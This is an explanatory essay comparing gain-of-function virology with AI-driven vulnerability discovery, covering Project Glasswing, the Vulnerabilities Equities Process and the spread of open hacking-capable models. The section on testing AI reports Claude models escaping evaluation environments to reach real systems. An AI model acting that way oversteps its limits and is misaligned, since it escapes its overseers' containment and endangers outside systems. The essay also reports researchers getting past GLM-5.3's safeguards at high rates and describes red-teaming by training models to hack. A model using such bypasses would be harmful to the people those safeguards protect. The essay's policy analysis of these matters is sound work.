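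The COVID-19 pandemic bore out much of this. In 2017, American researchers showed that remdesivir protected mice from a mouse-adapted SARS virus, and in 2020 it became the first drug that American regulators approved for COVID-19, though its benefit to patients was modest. The vaccines saved far more lives, and several of the best used a stabilised form of the spike protein that scientists had developed while studying MERS, in work that didn't require a more dangerous virus.

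Protection also has to arrive in time. In 2009 most American vaccine doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, because manufacturers needed months to grow the vaccine virus. Knowing about a few mutations earlier would not have sped up production much.

After the US government published its funding ban in July 2026, Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a Californian hospital, told Infection Control Today that ending all such research "undermines our primary defense" (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026). His objection is strong for studies of drug resistance and for animal models, but much weaker for the ferret experiments, whose main practical benefit after 15 years is somewhat better-informed surveillance.

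### Keeping a software flaw or disclosing it

A government that discovers an unknown software flaw can either tell the maker, which protects everyone who installs the patch, or keep the flaw secret so that its spies, soldiers or police can use it. American agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current rules for this process in November 2017.

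An agency that finds or buys a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA). Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it, and then try to agree on whether to disclose it or keep it secret. If they can't, a board with members from ten departments and agencies votes. They consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for intelligence and how likely others are to find it. At least once a year, they review each flaw they have kept. But an agreement with a vendor or a foreign government can exempt a flaw from the process. The government has said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept.

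The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company in early 2017, after someone had apparently stolen its exploit for the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 unpatched computers in about 150 countries, disrupting many British hospitals.

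The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how often other people find the same one. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated the yearly rate at 15 to 20 per cent.

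The studies counted different things. RAND took flaws from people who had reason to hide them and recorded when those flaws became public. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to software makers, whose products many researchers were searching at once. At 5.7 per cent a year, outsiders would find about a quarter of the flaws in a stockpile within five years, and at 20 per cent they would find about two-thirds.

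If others will soon find the same flaw, a defender has good reason to find it first and fix it. But an agency that finds it and stays silent leaves its own citizens exposed to whoever finds it next, so it can't justify a secret stockpile by saying that its enemies would find the flaws anyway.

AI has made the 2017 estimates out of date. Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from January 2027 it will generally give software makers 30 days, instead of 90, to deal with a serious flaw before it publishes the details, and 45 days for other flaws. Anthropic explains that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve.

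The company doesn't give a rediscovery rate, but the new deadline implies how large an increase it would offset. At 20 per cent a year, a flaw has about a 5 per cent chance of being rediscovered within 90 days. For the chance to be the same within 30 days, other people would have to find flaws three times as fast, or about 49 per cent a year. At that rate, an agency that reviewed its stockpile annually would find that outsiders had already discovered about half of the flaws in it.

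Outside evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In September 2026 the security researcher Patrick Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in Anthropic's public records before the company reported them (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November the records marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two. Garrity thinks other people found these flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's own models may have found some of them twice, and so large an increase in two months may be partly due to better bookkeeping.

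### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was the largest public attempt so far to give defenders a dangerous capability first. In February 2026 the company released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public, even though the model had already found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public.

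The programme started on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

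The model's hacking skill was a by-product, so it already existed when Anthropic had to decide what to do with it. Glasswing is therefore easier to justify than an experiment that creates a new virus, because cancelling Glasswing would have removed its benefit without removing the danger.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported that the project's partners had found their first 10,000 serious flaws by late May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

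Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview found 6,202 flaws there that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

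On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner's software could affect more than 100 million people. It forecast that many rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release their models without adequate safeguards.

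### The end of the head start

OpenAI caught up almost immediately. By 23 June, its GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI restricted its cyber models too, so its progress mattered less to attackers than the arrival of a model they could download.

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety. Z.ai was following the same idea as Glasswing, but it gave defenders a much shorter head start.

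In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

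Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making Z.ai's model look reckless, but government testers had already found that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February.

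Defenders therefore had a head start of a little under five months, from 7 April to about the end of August. The release that mattered most came sooner than Anthropic had forecast, less than three months after the forecast. But the forecast was about many companies, and one open model isn't enough to tell whether that part was right.

Repairs went much more slowly than discovery. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the position for open-source software on 2 November.

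| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms had confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

Of the reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of everything they received. The dashboard had shown 421 patches in early September, so they were fixing about 26 flaws a week. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 reports would take more than three years to clear, although some describe things that don't need fixing.

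Garrity, of VulnCheck, gives figures that look much worse. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes in all, 15 of them since September. He took these figures from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which omits many of the patches that the dashboard includes. The dashboard is probably more accurate about repairs, but the mismatch supports Schneier's complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic asks people to trust it and releases too few details.

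Critics also doubt how dangerous the flaws were. Among findings for which the ledger gave both ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent as serious and maintainers 51.3 per cent. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of the reports Anthropic sent him, rejected 19 and judged six to be real but of low severity. False reports take up time that volunteers could spend fixing real flaws.

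Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that the flaws were less useful to attackers than Anthropic had implied. But maintainers had patched many of them before the details came out, so successful defence could also explain the low number.

It is also hard to tell whether GLM-5.3 has done much harm. Blanco reports, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it by early October. That is mildly reassuring, although attackers rarely announce which model they used. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) mentions outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere later in the autumn, but their timing alone is not evidence that AI was involved.

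Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open models had made the question of restricting Mythos irrelevant. This goes too far, because companies that fix their own code, such as Mozilla, made good use of the five-month head start. It was much less useful to volunteers with long queues of reports and to hospitals that are slow to install patches.

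### Testing AI for dangerous abilities

Developers often deliberately make a version of a model more dangerous to learn what attackers might do with it. In 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. That version still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger, and this finding contributed to its decision to publish the original model's weights.

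In *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, Aaron Roberts points out that regulators restrict gain-of-function research on viruses but encourage the similar practice of red-teaming AI models, in which testers look for weaknesses and hidden abilities. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* raises the same problem for systems that might try to disempower people, since nobody can check that a detector for the abilities they would need works without building some of those abilities. One person replied that all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter, and that the important question is how dangerous the new function is.

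The comparison with gain-of-function research fits some tests better than others. Testers who switch off a model's safeguards and ask it to attack a simulated network are measuring an ability it already has, much as a virologist might study a natural strain. Giving the model better tools or instructions is a borderline case, because these can let it do things it couldn't do before. Training it further to hack better is gain-of-function work in the full sense, since the experimenters are trying to create the dangerous property. OpenAI's experiment and Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 both meet that standard.

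Some of the difference in treatment is justified. A company usually tests a model it intends to sell, so if it skipped the test, customers and attackers would get the same abilities without warning. Testers can also delete a dangerous version, which doesn't multiply on its own as a virus does. And they can often study a worrying behaviour more safely in a small, weak model, an option virologists seldom have.

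But testing can cause accidents. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Security* page announced an investigation of three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an evaluation environment and accessed real systems. These were failures of containment, like laboratory leaks. The tests were informative only if the models had the skill being tested, and that skill made the escapes more dangerous.

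A test that finds a dangerous ability helps people only if the company responds by delaying the release, strengthening its safeguards or warning defenders. If the company would release the model whatever the result, making a more dangerous version to test adds risk for almost no benefit.

Anthropic has used a broader version of the argument to justify developing frontier AI. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Critics reply that another strong competitor makes everyone move faster, which helps make the prediction come true. GLM-5.3 supports the claim that others would have built such a model, but it doesn't show when they would have done so if Anthropic had not demonstrated what was possible. A delay of a year or two would have helped defenders far more than five months.

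### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should worry less about who has a dangerous capability and more about how well society can withstand it. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. By resilience they mean the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

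The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares AI with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to make it fail. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found bugs on a scale that no person could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they knew their own systems better and ran the tools continually.

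Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers could bring down major websites for a time on the early internet, and they don't expect the change to AI to be smooth. They call Glasswing "important but insufficient". They would extend AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They would also pay experts to report flaws in products beyond those of technology companies. They argue that if restrictions delay attackers by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for when the restrictions fail.

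The comparison with fuzzers has limits. A fuzzer usually finds a crash that a skilled person then has to turn into an attack, but Mythos Preview could do both steps. Defenders' better knowledge of their own systems also gives them little advantage in open-source software, because attackers can read the same code.

Even so, the arithmetic supports spending more on repairs. If defenders fixed 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, a five-month head start would let them fix 41 per cent before attackers caught up. Doubling the head start would raise that to 65 per cent, and doubling the pace of repair would raise it to 67 per cent. The gains are similar, but faster repair keeps helping after the head start ends and does not require persuading a foreign developer to wait.

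Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is politically harder than restriction. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but preparing thousands of hospitals and local governments takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which they don't think the US government is good at. Restrictions can at least start immediately, and the slower a government is to prepare, the more it needs the delay they provide.

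The recommendations for biology are to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These controls target attackers and do nothing about a natural outbreak. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and spare vaccine factories would help against a pandemic whether the virus came from a bird, a laboratory or a terrorist, and none of them requires anyone to make a more dangerous virus. However, they would not replace a vaccine matched to the virus, and they cost far more than a few ferret experiments.
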